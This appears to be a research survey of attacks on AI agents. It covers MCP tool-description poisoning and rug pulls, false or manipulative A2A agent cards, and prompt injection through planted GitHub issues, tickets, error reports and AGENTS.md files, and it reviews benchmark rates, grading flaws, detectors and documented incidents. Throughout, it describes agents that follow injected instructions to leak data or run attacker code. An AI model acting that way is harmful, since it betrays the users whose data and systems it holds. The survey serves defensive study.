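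Huang and colleagues' test can't really support their conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Most of the applications used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Cursor, which did worst, used its default selection of models. Claude Desktop's protection came mainly from the model's refusals. Two applications passed the disguised-link test only because they run in a terminal, which can't display such links.

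Li and Gao provide a better comparison because they tested the same models in several applications. With GPT-4o, poisoned descriptions that targeted an application's built-in tools worked in 80% of trials in Cursor, 40% in Cline and 20% in Windsurf. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they worked in every trial in all the applications tested. Each figure comes from only five trials, but the results suggest that the application can make a difference when a model follows poisoned descriptions only some of the time. The uniform results for frameworks may therefore not apply to finished applications, which, unlike frameworks, come with their own instructions to the model, default permissions and approval dialogs.

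### Why success rates are hard to compare

DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox, only 3.6% in the cross-framework study, and 90.0% in *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). *When the Manual Lies* ran 32 attacks five times each in a sandbox, an isolated test computer, and counted a success only if the harm occurred there, such as a deleted file. This standard is stricter than MCPTox's, so the definition of success can't explain why the 90.0% rate is higher than MCPTox's. Much of the increase must come from differences in the attacks and the software around the model.

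GPT-4o's rate also differs between studies: it was 99.7% in *When the Manual Lies* but 25.1% for tool poisoning in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026). A single rate is of little use for judging a model unless readers know which test produced it, and comparisons are safest within one study.

Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, points out that even within a study, one rate can mix cases where the model refuses, cases where it attempts the harmful action but the application blocks it, and cases where the attack succeeds. A developer would respond to these differently. A model that often attempts harmful calls is a risk even if its current application blocks them, because another application may not.

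Grading can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier experiment, in which four small open-weight models received either clean or poisoned tool descriptions. The grading program took into account whether the description was poisoned, which cast doubt on the initial result that successful attacks seemed to occur only with poisoned descriptions. If a user asked an agent to read a note and send it to a colleague, and the agent did exactly that, the program would have counted this as normal with a clean description but could have counted it as a successful attack with a poisoned one.

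The researchers regraded the runs by behaviour alone. Of the 70 results that the program had labelled as attacks or attempted hijackings, 58 were cases where the agent had correctly done what the user asked. Three confirmed transfers of protected data and one unauthorised message remained. All four came from Qwen2.5-7B when it was given poisoned tool descriptions, so the danger was real but much rarer than the program's labels had suggested.

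The experiment was also much smaller than it looked. Its 10,200 recorded runs contained only 180 different requests, and repeating a request to the same model always produced the same output. Of the 180 distinct outputs, 84 were unusable, including all 45 from Mistral-7B. Ahmed and Abbas argue that an unusable output shouldn't count as resistance, since it doesn't show how the model would behave if it worked properly.

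They propose catching the grading error by keeping an agent's behaviour fixed, switching the label from "clean" to "poisoned", and checking that the grade stays the same. Shaikh and Montaruli's grading would probably pass, because it looks for the attacker's address or the planted secret rather than the label, and they checked 1,259 transcripts by hand. Their study is weaker on the other point because it had no runs with clean descriptions, so its results don't distinguish models that resist attacks from models that seldom manage to use tools at all. Difficulty using tools might help explain DeepSeek-R1's low rate, which was identical across the nine similar set-ups.

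### Whether capable models are safer

A more capable model is better at carrying out a hidden instruction, especially one with several steps. It should also be better at noticing that the instruction is unrelated to the user's request. Studies disagree about which effect is stronger.

Results from earlier models mostly support the view that capability raises the risk. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) ran 2,000 attacks on ten agents with working tools and found that the models that performed best were also more vulnerable. *When the Manual Lies* reports a "Paradox of Capability", with rates of 99.7% for GPT-4o and 72.3% for Qwen3 32B. It suggests that attacks on Qwen3 sometimes failed because the model couldn't follow the attacker's instructions. But Qwen3 completed 98% of the users' own tasks, about as many as GPT-4o, so it could generally use the tools.

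The relationship is often reversed among newer models. Anthropic's newest models in the cross-framework study had rates below 2%, compared with 12 to 15% for the previous generation. But Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, larger and smaller OpenAI models had similar rates, between 18% and 25%.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied tools that web pages offer to agents, and compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The success rates of three description-based attacks were 13 to 18 percentage points lower on the newer models, while the rate for another stayed at 36%. Attacks that exploited the way pages register their tools still worked at least 94% of the time. Better models can help defend against misleading text, but they can't be expected to fix a weakness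 in the protocol.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models through outside text. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability. This probably explains why Anthropic's and Mistral's models moved in opposite directions as they became more capable. Capability seems to make resistance possible, but developers probably have to train for it.

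The lowest rates may be misleading for two reasons. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training and could do worse against new ones. In the competition, where people could invent and adjust attacks, every model failed at least some of the time. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What a simple scanner catches

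Shaikh and Montaruli argue that frameworks could offer some protection with little overhead. A framework could store a digital fingerprint of each description when the user approves it and raise an alarm if the description changes, which would expose rug pulls. It could also scan descriptions for suspicious text.

They built a scanner that looks for instruction patterns, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. The search for instruction patterns accounted for every detection, and the other two checks added only false alarms. Some of the scenarios it missed had nothing suspicious in the description because the attack came later, in a tool's result.

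Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that mention another tool, for instance to recommend it for a different purpose. A scanner like this one would therefore be likely to flag a note in `delete_event` that recommends `decline_invitation` for other people's meetings, although the note helps the model choose. A developer who blocked every flagged description would stop fewer than half of the attacks and lose some of the most useful descriptions.

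### Who should prevent it

Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, and all five reports were rejected. The organisations gave different reasons:

- **The MCP software kit's maintainers** replied that protection against rug pulls comes from the application reviewing tool calls. A change notification wouldn't help, in their view, because the attacker's server controls it.
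- **LangChain**, which received two reports, replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the server supplies it and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". It described the other behaviour, in which calls skip a check of their arguments, as intended.
- **Microsoft** replied that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted.
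- **deepset**, which makes the Haystack framework, replied that users should vet outside servers as they would any other outside service. It agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli call the result a "structural accountability vacuum", since each organisation expects another to deal with the problem. That leaves only the model's own resistance, which no provider guarantees. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, this resistance ranged from almost complete to about half.

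The organisations' argument is reasonable when the server runs on the user's own computer. A malicious program installed there often has access to the user's files already, and may not need a model to steal them. The argument is weaker for a remote server, which can't normally read the user's files but can use poisoned text to reach them indirectly through the user's other tools.

It is also hard for users to vet servers themselves. Many applications don't show them the full tool descriptions, and a server can change after they have checked it. Someone other than the original publisher may make that change. In mid-2025, Li and Gao found 212 registry listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again, and 304 that pointed to addresses someone else could take over because the owner had renamed the account. A new owner could have put a different server at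 an address that users already trusted.

Poisoning seems to have been rare at that time. Li and Gao collected roughly 52,500 listings from four registries, and their scanner flagged 18 servers for suspicious or vulnerable descriptions. An earlier survey cited by Huang and colleagues reported signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. The difference is too large to be chance and probably reflects what each scanner counts as suspicious. Neither figure measures how many publishers meant to do harm. A single poisoned server can also affect many users if it is popular.

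The most practical way to divide responsibility is probably by what each party can see. A framework or application receives every description and can detect a change without judging whether the text is malicious, which avoids most of LangChain's objection to validation. The application also controls the approval dialog, so it can show the full arguments of a call. Users can reasonably decide which publishers to trust, but only the software can detect that a description they approved has since changed.

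## False and manipulative agent cards

A false agent card can bring an outsider into the workflow, whereas a poisoned tool description usually does its harm through tools the user already has. If the orchestrator selects an agent based on a false card, it sends the agent a task and whatever context the task needs, and later steps may rely on what the agent returns. In the meeting example, an agent falsely listed as able to handle invitations would receive details of who is meeting whom and when. It could then falsely report that it had declined the invitation, when it had never contacted Priya, and the orchestrator might book something else for Thursday.

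*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a gap in A2A itself. The skills on a card are the publisher's own claims, and the protocol gives clients no way to check them. A malicious agent can follow every rule, including the optional ones, while copying confidential data and returning invented results. The researchers confirmed the gap by building a formal model of the rules and using a program to search it for permitted sequences of steps that cause harm. This shows that the specification allows the attack, but not that anyone has carried it out.

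Lotfi and colleagues contrast A2A with MCP, where they say the application has full control of the servers. That seems too strong, since an application can't see the code of a remote MCP server either. The bigger difference is that an MCP tool normally receives just the arguments in its schema, such as an event ID, while an A2A agent receives a task in ordinary language and can pause to ask for more information.

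An agent can also ask for the user's login details. Suppose the user's agent passes a task to a second agent, which passes it to a third. If the third needs access to an account, its request goes back to the user without any record of which agent made it. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a malicious agent in the middle could keep the login details and reuse them.

### What manipulated cards are for

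Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort card manipulations into ten kinds, in three groups: manipulating selection, misrepresenting capabilities and evading detection.

A manipulative agent card is designed to get its agent chosen over competitors. It may contain an instruction to the orchestrator, exaggerated claims like those that get tools called, or text meant to influence an automated checker.

An agent card can mislead the orchestrator about what the agent does, most simply by listing a skill the agent doesn't have. It can also list skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose, such as cryptocurrency transactions for a weather assistant, or skills that look harmless separately but do harm in combination. A false claim about a skill can read exactly like a true one, whereas an instruction or a boast has to appear in the card's text to have any effect.

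An attacker can publish a false or manipulative agent card on a new domain, or break into an existing provider's website and replace the genuine card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider the second case more serious because users may already have vetted and approved the provider.

### Whether orchestrators choose the wrong card

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu et al., 2026) tested whether models can pick out a genuine agent card from near-copies. Each copy differed in one small detail, such as the version number, and the attack succeeded if the model chose any of the copies. With ten copies, the average success rate was about 82% each for travel, healthcare and finance. Grok 4 did best of the models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

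The 82% sounds alarming, but a model that chose at random would pick a copy even more often. Li and colleagues also tried smaller numbers of copies, and those results are close to chance too:

| Copies beside the genuine card | Model chose a copy | Random choice would pick a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 (average of several models) | 82% | 91% |

The models mostly couldn't tell the cards apart. This is to be expected when two cards differ only in their version numbers, since nothing in the text shows which one is genuine. The test is good evidence that orchestrators need some other way to identify a publisher, but it doesn't show that false cards are especially persuasive.

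A second test concerned "capability cloaking", in which an agent's card lists only harmless functions but its code does something else. Li and colleagues put one such agent into a sample system from the A2A project, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted the attack as successful if the system didn't notice the mismatch, and it succeeded every time. The 100% success rate means little, because the sample system had no way to compare an agent's behaviour with its card. The effect on ordinary tasks is more informative. With just one false agent in the group, the whole system's score fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance.

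*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) looks at wording instead. A model wrote 106 flight-booking requests, such as one for two seats from Los Angeles to New York. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose among several agent cards, including one for an air ticketing agent and an altered copy of that card.

| Difference between the two ticketing cards | Card the models preferred | How often they chose it |
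|---|---|---|
| One name three times as long, with the same meaning | Shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description pasted in three times | Longer description | 89.6% |
| One positive description, one negative | Positive | About 98% |
| Two descriptions of similar tone | The slightly more positive one | 84% |

The second result is the oddest, because repeating a description adds no information. The models never chose the card with the single description. When they didn't choose the card that repeated it, they sent the request to a general orchestrator agent. Extra length had little effect in the earlier experiments on tools, so this preference may depend on the set-up.

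The 98% is less surprising, since a model has good reason to avoid an agent whose card describes it negatively. The 84% is better evidence that tone matters when both descriptions are reasonable. But each trial compared only one or two pairs of cards, and the 106 requests were similar, so the percentages are less certain than the number of requests suggests. Qiao and colleagues also don't report changing the order of the cards, which strongly affects how models choose between tools.

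In a third study, Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026) tested card poisoning in a controlled set-up. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the study showed that manipulated cards can redirect orchestrators to an attacker's address, and compared ways of detecting such cards.

### How few public cards there are

In all these tests, the attacker's card or agent was already in front of the orchestrator. Outside the laboratory, it would have to get there first:

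*P*(false agent gets the task) = *P*(its card is among the candidates) × *P*(orchestrator chooses it, given that it is there)

The experiments on selection measure only the second factor. The best evidence about the first is a census by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, who checked 36.1 million registered domains from a March 2026 web index for agent cards. They found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains.

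Two people independently labelled every card as benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300, and all ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious. After discussing those ten, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein. Its description included, amid ordinary marketing text, an instruction to recommend Einstein above other such agents, which is closer to pushy advertising than to theft.

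The annotators saw only the text of the cards and didn't test the agents. A card that listed a plausible but false skill would have looked benign to them, so the census can't show how many public cards are untrue. The census also found only one malicious card, which is too few to estimate how common such cards are.

The census probably missed some cards as well. Companies may keep theirs in private registries or on internal networks, and the count excludes any file that lacks one of A2A's eight required fields. That exclusion could matter, since Kin Lane, who helped build a public directory of agent cards, reports that most published cards are not actually A2A (*Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, 2026).

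An orchestrator that searched the open web for agents in 2026 would have found few. Many orchestrators probably choose from a short list of agents that a developer has approved, so an attacker can't get a card considered just by publishing it and has to compromise an approved provider or the registry that lists it. For these systems, success rates measured in the laboratory are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed. The rates are more relevant to open marketplaces, where anyone can publish a card and a model chooses among them. Such marketplaces could grow quickly, as the number of public MCP servers did.

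### Checking cards before use

SecCard, a checker that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built, examines a card before the orchestrator reads it. It has three parts:

1. A format check rejects files that don't follow the A2A specification.
2. A set of fixed rules looks for signs of manipulation, such as instructions, superlatives and skills that don't match the agent's description, and adds up a severity score.
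3. A separate language model, the judge, reads the card and calls it benign, suspicious or malicious. The judge has no tools or memory, so a card that manages to manipulate it can't make it do anything else.

SecCard doesn't combine the results into one decision. An operator might admit benign cards automatically and have a person review the rest.

The researchers tested nine judges on two sets of manipulated cards. For the first, they made ten altered versions of each of 60 benign cards from the census, one for each kind of manipulation. For the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 manipulated cards from scratch. The last column of the table shows how the same judges treated the 282 benign cards in the census.

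| Judge | Altered real cards caught | Unaltered originals wrongly flagged | Synthetic cards caught | Benign census cards wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% | 17.0% |
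| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0% | 70.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% | 44.0% |
| Phi-4 | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 14.9% |

These figures are for the judge alone, without the fixed rules. The scoring is also somewhat strict, because a judge got no credit for calling a malicious card merely suspicious, although a careful operator would still have held the card back.

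GPT-5.5 was clearly the best judge overall, but its 1.7% false-positive rate comes from one wrongly flagged card out of 60. On the full census, it caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its 39 warnings were false alarms. A person could easily review that many cards, but an orchestrator that rejected every flagged card would lose some honest agents.

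The other judges' false alarms are harder to explain. The 60 originals were a random sample of the benign census cards, so a judge should flag about the same share of each. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 5.0% of the sample but 25.9% of the whole set. That gap is too large to be chance, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't explain it. Until someone does, the census figures are the safer estimate of how many honest cards a judge would reject, because they cover more cards.

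Exaggerated claims were among the hardest manipulations to catch, as they were for tool description filters. On the synthetic cards, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 97% of direct instructions but only 57% of attempts to influence ranking. GPT-5.4-mini caught 97% and 31%.

GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the altered real cards with deceptive skills. It couldn't test the skills, so the deception must have been visible in the text. The result therefore doesn't extend to false claims that read like true ones. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a benign card can still behave maliciously once it has the task.

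### What a signature proves

Signatures, which are optional in A2A, address a different problem, which is whether a card really comes from its supposed publisher. According to a guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, the publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, with fixed rules for spacing and field order, so that the same card always produces the same text, and then signs that text with a private key. The client puts the received card into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the content, the check fails.

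Signing a card protects against someone who alters it on its way to the client or substitutes another one. The AG2 agent framework's *Card Signing* documentation page notes that a secure web connection protects a card only in transit, while a signature stays with the card when a registry or cache stores it. A signature could also have let the client identify the genuine card among the near-copies in *A2ASecBench*, if the client already had the right publisher's key.

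That condition is important because a card can give the address where the client should fetch the key. An attacker can sign a false card with their own key and include that key's address in the card, and the signature will be valid. Lotfi and colleagues list the lack of clear rules about which keys to trust as a separate weakness of A2A.

Even with a trusted key, the signature covers only the card's text, not the agent's behaviour. An agent whose signed card says it declines invitations may be unable to decline them, or may keep a copy of every invitation. A valid signature does make it easier to hold the company responsible afterwards.

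A verified identity might even lead an orchestrator to trust an agent too much. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal, and labelled each as belonging to the orchestrator's own model family or to another. The orchestrators obtained the risky sub-agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were correct and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The eight orchestrators included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, so the problem also affects newer models. However, the set of models behind the labels could change along with the labels, which may explain part of the increase.

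Mao and colleagues then tried proving to one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, that the labels were genuine. Its harm score rose in all three programs, from 17.6 to 24.1, from 20.6 to 23.4 and only from 16.7 to 16.9. Hiding the labels also raised harm slightly in two of the programs, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The experiment used displayed labels rather than signed A2A cards, but it gives developers a reason to keep proof of identity separate from the decision about which agent is suitable.

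To check the claims themselves, Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent organisation sign a time-limited statement that a particular agent has a particular skill. Before sending a sensitive task, the client would have to verify this statement using a key obtained separately from the card. Adding this rule closed the gap in their formal model. In practice, the client would rely on how well the organisation had tested the agent, and the agent could still behave differently after the test.

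## Documented incidents and public demonstrations

Laboratory tests show how often an attack can work, but not whether anyone has used it. Much of the public record outside the laboratory comes from security companies, and news reports don't always distinguish a theft from a demonstration that theft is possible.

The cases differ in whether an attacker targeted real users or researchers attacked their own accounts. They also differ in whether the problem came from a tool's description, a tool's output, malicious code or an accidental routing error. The origin of the problem determines which remedies could have worked. For example, checking tool descriptions would not detect malicious code.

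| Date | System | Attack or demonstration | Origin of the trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | WhatsApp tools in Cursor | Demonstration | A changed tool description and, in another test, a message |
| May 2025 | GitHub's tools in Claude Desktop | Demonstration | Tool output (a planted bug report) |
| September 2025 | `postmark-mcp`, an email server | Real attack, number of victims unknown | Malicious code |
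| November 2025 | ServiceNow's agents | Demonstration | Tool output (a planted ticket) |
| June 2026 | Coding agents connected to Sentry | Demonstration | Tool output (a false error report) |
| June 2026 | Business agents | Real attacks according to Microsoft, without details | Changed tool descriptions |
| September 2026 | Four coding agents | Flaw found by researchers | Code that could differ from the reviewed version |
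| October 2026 | A coding agent on a customer's computer | Real attack, stopped in time | A planted instruction file |

### Descriptions that change after approval

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) describes an attack on Cursor when it was connected to two MCP servers. One was `whatsapp-mcp`, which lets an assistant read and send a user's WhatsApp messages. The other was the researchers' own, with a tool that returned a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but the server later replaced it with one that changed how the model used WhatsApp. When the user next sent a message, the model sent it to the researchers' number together with the user's chat history.

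The attack combined a rug pull with tool shadowing. The fact-of-the-day tool never had to run, so isolating its server from the rest of the computer wouldn't have helped. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the assistant had permission to read the messages and the stolen text left through WhatsApp itself. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed a phone number instead of a name and only part of the text at a time.

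Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, describes the scenario as a simulation, so nobody's real messages were at stake. Invariant Labs doesn't mention any response from WhatsApp or Cursor. On 9 April, Willison also asked whether a message from a stranger might be enough for an attack, without any malicious server. Invariant Labs added an experiment the same day showing that it could be. The assistant read the researchers' message when it listed the user's chats, and then leaked the user's contacts.

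The researchers found it slightly harder to attack through a message than through a tool description. They suggest that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions, partly because of how developers train them. If so, a description is an especially good place for an attacker to put instructions, although sending someone a message is much easier than getting them to install a server. The evidence is weak because the researchers tried only one set-up and didn't measure success rates.

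Later that month, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described a poisoned tool description that makes the model forward the whole conversation when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could instead choose a trigger that indicates valuable data, such as the name of an internal project.

These demonstrations date from MCP's first months. Microsoft (2026) wrote on 30 June 2026 that such techniques had since been "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents". Its article illustrates them with a finance team whose agent is connected to the company's supplier records and email, and to an outside service that checks bank details. The team has approved the service without a separate security review. An update then changes only the service's tool description. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier,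 the agent gives a normal answer but also collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and sends a summary of them to the service.

Microsoft's account is important evidence that attackers have used changed descriptions outside the laboratory, but nobody else can check it. Microsoft names no victim, gives no count and says it won't disclose details of any affected organisation. It doesn't say whether the finance team is based on a real case. In its view, the attack exploits the trust that customers place in outside tools, not a flaw in its Copilot software. It advises customers to review changes to descriptions and recommends several of its own products for doing so.

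### Text planted where an agent will read it

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack that needs no malicious tool. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private, and anyone can report a problem with a public one by opening an "issue". The researchers set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pac-Man game, then planted an issue containing instructions in the public repository.

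A user working in Claude Desktop with GitHub's official MCP server asked Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues for a game. Claude read an issue planted by an attacker, fetched data from the user's private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the game, where anyone could see it. The data included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

Every tool in this case worked as described, so better descriptions would have made no difference. Invariant Labs says that GitHub's server code isn't at fault and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each call by default, but many users choose to allow calls permanently. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens, partly to protect against prompt injection, but such a scan probably wouldn't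 have detected a salary.

The AI Incident Database also lists the same article, as *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), although the only data exposed belonged to the demonstration account. Anyone using the database to count real leaks would first have to remove reports like this one.

In June 2026, researchers at Tenet Security showed that planted text can also make an agent run an attacker's code. Their target was Sentry, which collects error reports from running software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, an attacker can send Sentry a false error report using a credential that Sentry describes as safe to publish. When a developer asks a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent reads the false report through Sentry's MCP tool and follows the instructions in it. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that the code runs with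 the developer's privileges, and that agents ran it even when told to ignore it.

### Agents that recruit one another

The security company AppOmni targeted Now Assist, a group of AI agents in ServiceNow's software for handling workplace requests. It used a planted ticket to reach a powerful agent through a weaker one. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November.

If a Now Assist agent can't finish a task alone, an orchestrator searches that agent's team for the most suitable agent to help. Many customers may not realise how large these teams are. By default, agents that a company deploys in the same chat assistant join the same team, and each can receive requests from the others.

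Aaron Costello, who led the research, used two of ServiceNow's standard agents, one that categorises tickets and another that can read and change records. From an account with few permissions, Costello created a ticket containing instructions to copy the text of a confidential ticket into it. When an administrator had the categorising agent process the new ticket, that agent enlisted the record-management agent, which copied the text. The low-permission account could then read it.

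The attack worked because the agents acted with the administrator's permissions instead of the ticket writer's. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was active the whole time. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send the contents of records out by email.

The orchestrator chose the right agent for copying a record, the record-management agent, so this was not misrouting in the usual sense. But the administrator had never asked for a copy. Clearer agent descriptions might even have helped the attack by making the right agent easier to find.

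ServiceNow told AppOmni that it had intended this behaviour, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni agrees that the attack depends on settings that customers control, and says it succeeds only if tools can run without human supervision. AppOmni describes only its own tests, not an attack on a customer. The AI Agent Index, a database of agents and their safety practices hosted at MIT, lists the finding under known incidents, with a note that it is "risk research, not an incident report".

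### Malicious code behind a harmless description

The `postmark-mcp` package almost certainly did real harm, and that harm didn't depend on how the model read tool descriptions. Postmark, which sends email for other companies' software, had published the code for an MCP server on GitHub. Somebody copied this code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public registry of software packages. The first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which came out on 17 September 2025 according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's server.

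Koi Security, which discovered the line, says that nothing else changed. A model using the server would therefore have seen the same description as before, written a correct call and received the usual confirmation. Being able to recognise every hidden instruction would not have made the model safer, because there were none. A fingerprint of the description wouldn't have revealed the change either.

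OSV, a public vulnerability database, classes the Postmark MCP attack as malicious code in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the new line of code "told agents" to copy the emails, which makes the attack sound like prompt injection.

Nobody has established how many people the attack affected. Koi Security counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations. Assuming that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, it estimated that the attacker received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. Koi Security presents the estimate of 300 organisations as conservative, but it may be too high. Paubox, an email security company, puts total downloads at 1,643, and if that is right, 1,500 can't have been a typical week. Some downloads would also have been of earlier, harmless versions,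 and one organisation can download a package many times.

Postmark responded that it had no connection with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. The developer deleted the package from npm without answering Koi Security's questions. This prevented new downloads, but installed copies kept running.

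Koi Security describes the developer as a person with a real name and a good reputation who may have turned against the users, while Postmark describes a malicious actor who spent 15 versions building trust. In either case, testing an early version would have found nothing wrong. Checking whether Postmark listed the package among its official tools would have been more useful.

Plugin marketplaces for coding agents lock each plugin to a reviewed version. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed that four agents didn't properly enforce this lock. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, explains that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the reviewed version but never verified that the code they received matched it. An attacker could have used the flaw, called Plugin4Shell, to run different code without the user clicking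 on anything.

### A planted file on a customer's computer

Forever Security, which monitors AI agents for other companies, reports an attack on a real computer in *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026. Its software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Developers use these files to give coding agents instructions about a project, such as how to run its tests. Codex, a coding agent, reads them before it starts work.

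Most of the file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but a passage near the end contained instructions to change Codex's settings. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) explains that the change registered a new tool server, which Codex would start automatically, installing the malicious package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so the server would also have started in later sessions in other folders. The attacker used the server only to run code, so the attack didn't depend on how the server's tools were described or whether the model ever chose one.

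Forever Security stopped the installation before any of the code ran. There was one known target and no known loss. The company couldn't determine how the file had reached the computer. Web pages can save files to the Downloads folder without a click, and the researchers built a page that did so, but the attacker may have used another route. David reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tested the page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking and displayed a notification, while Brave asked for approval. For the attack to work, the user would still have had to start an agent in the Downloads folder.

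When the researchers ran the file with Codex on an isolated system, the attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless program in place of the malware, and the real package ran only once. For Claude Code, they wrote a different file meant to redirect the agent's traffic to their server. It exposed a login token in about half of the tests. They consider Claude harder to fool, but the files had different aims, so the two rates can't be compared fairly.

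It is hard to tell how dangerous the original attack was. According to David, the campaign behind `function-color` spreads Windows malware, but the planted file relied on a Mac command, so the package might have done little on the computer it was aimed at. It is also unclear how many companies are exposed. Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but a note for security leaders at the top of the same article says only that half of the companies it measured had employees using coding agents. David couldn't independently verify the company's figures.

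Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because their agents are supposed to follow these files. This is Forever Security's opinion, not a response from either company.

### Honest mistakes in working products

Accidental routing errors seem to get much less public documentation than attacks. Salesforce's *3 Signs You’ve Outgrown a Single Agent* describes them, but it is an advertisement for a feature that lets several agents work together in Agentforce, the platform Salesforce's customers use to build agents.

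According to Salesforce, customers typically start with an agent that does one job, such as looking up orders, then add returns, product recommendations and other tasks. Eventually, a question about order status goes to returns, or a technical request goes to sales. Rewording the instructions fixes one such problem without removing the cause.

Salesforce calls this "intent collision" and attributes it to the growing amount of text. As its context fills with instructions, results and earlier conversation, the agent starts to ignore rules and mix up topics. The routing descriptions also get longer with each addition, and the router makes more mistakes. In the company's internal tests, these problems were most common when an agent had more than seven subagents.

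The general pattern is believable, since Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that adding agents to a team often disrupted routing that had worked before. But Salesforce publishes no error rates or description of its tests, so it isn't clear whether the threshold of seven applies to anyone else's software. Salesforce recommends splitting the agent into several specialised ones under a "Superagent", the feature it is promoting. The Superagent still has to route each request, so it can send a customer's question to the wrong agent if the descriptions of the billing and returns agents overlap.

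Users sometimes report routing errors themselves, as the Cursor user did whose calls to Obsidian went to GitHub and failed.

Attackers can also exploit honest mistakes. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that agents had installed such code inside corporate networks. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt to guide AI models to their documentation. Researchers found unclaimed references in these files on 120 domains, which a criminal could claim and use to supply malware. Neither the website's owner nor the agent needs to act maliciously, since the agent is just following an outdated reference.

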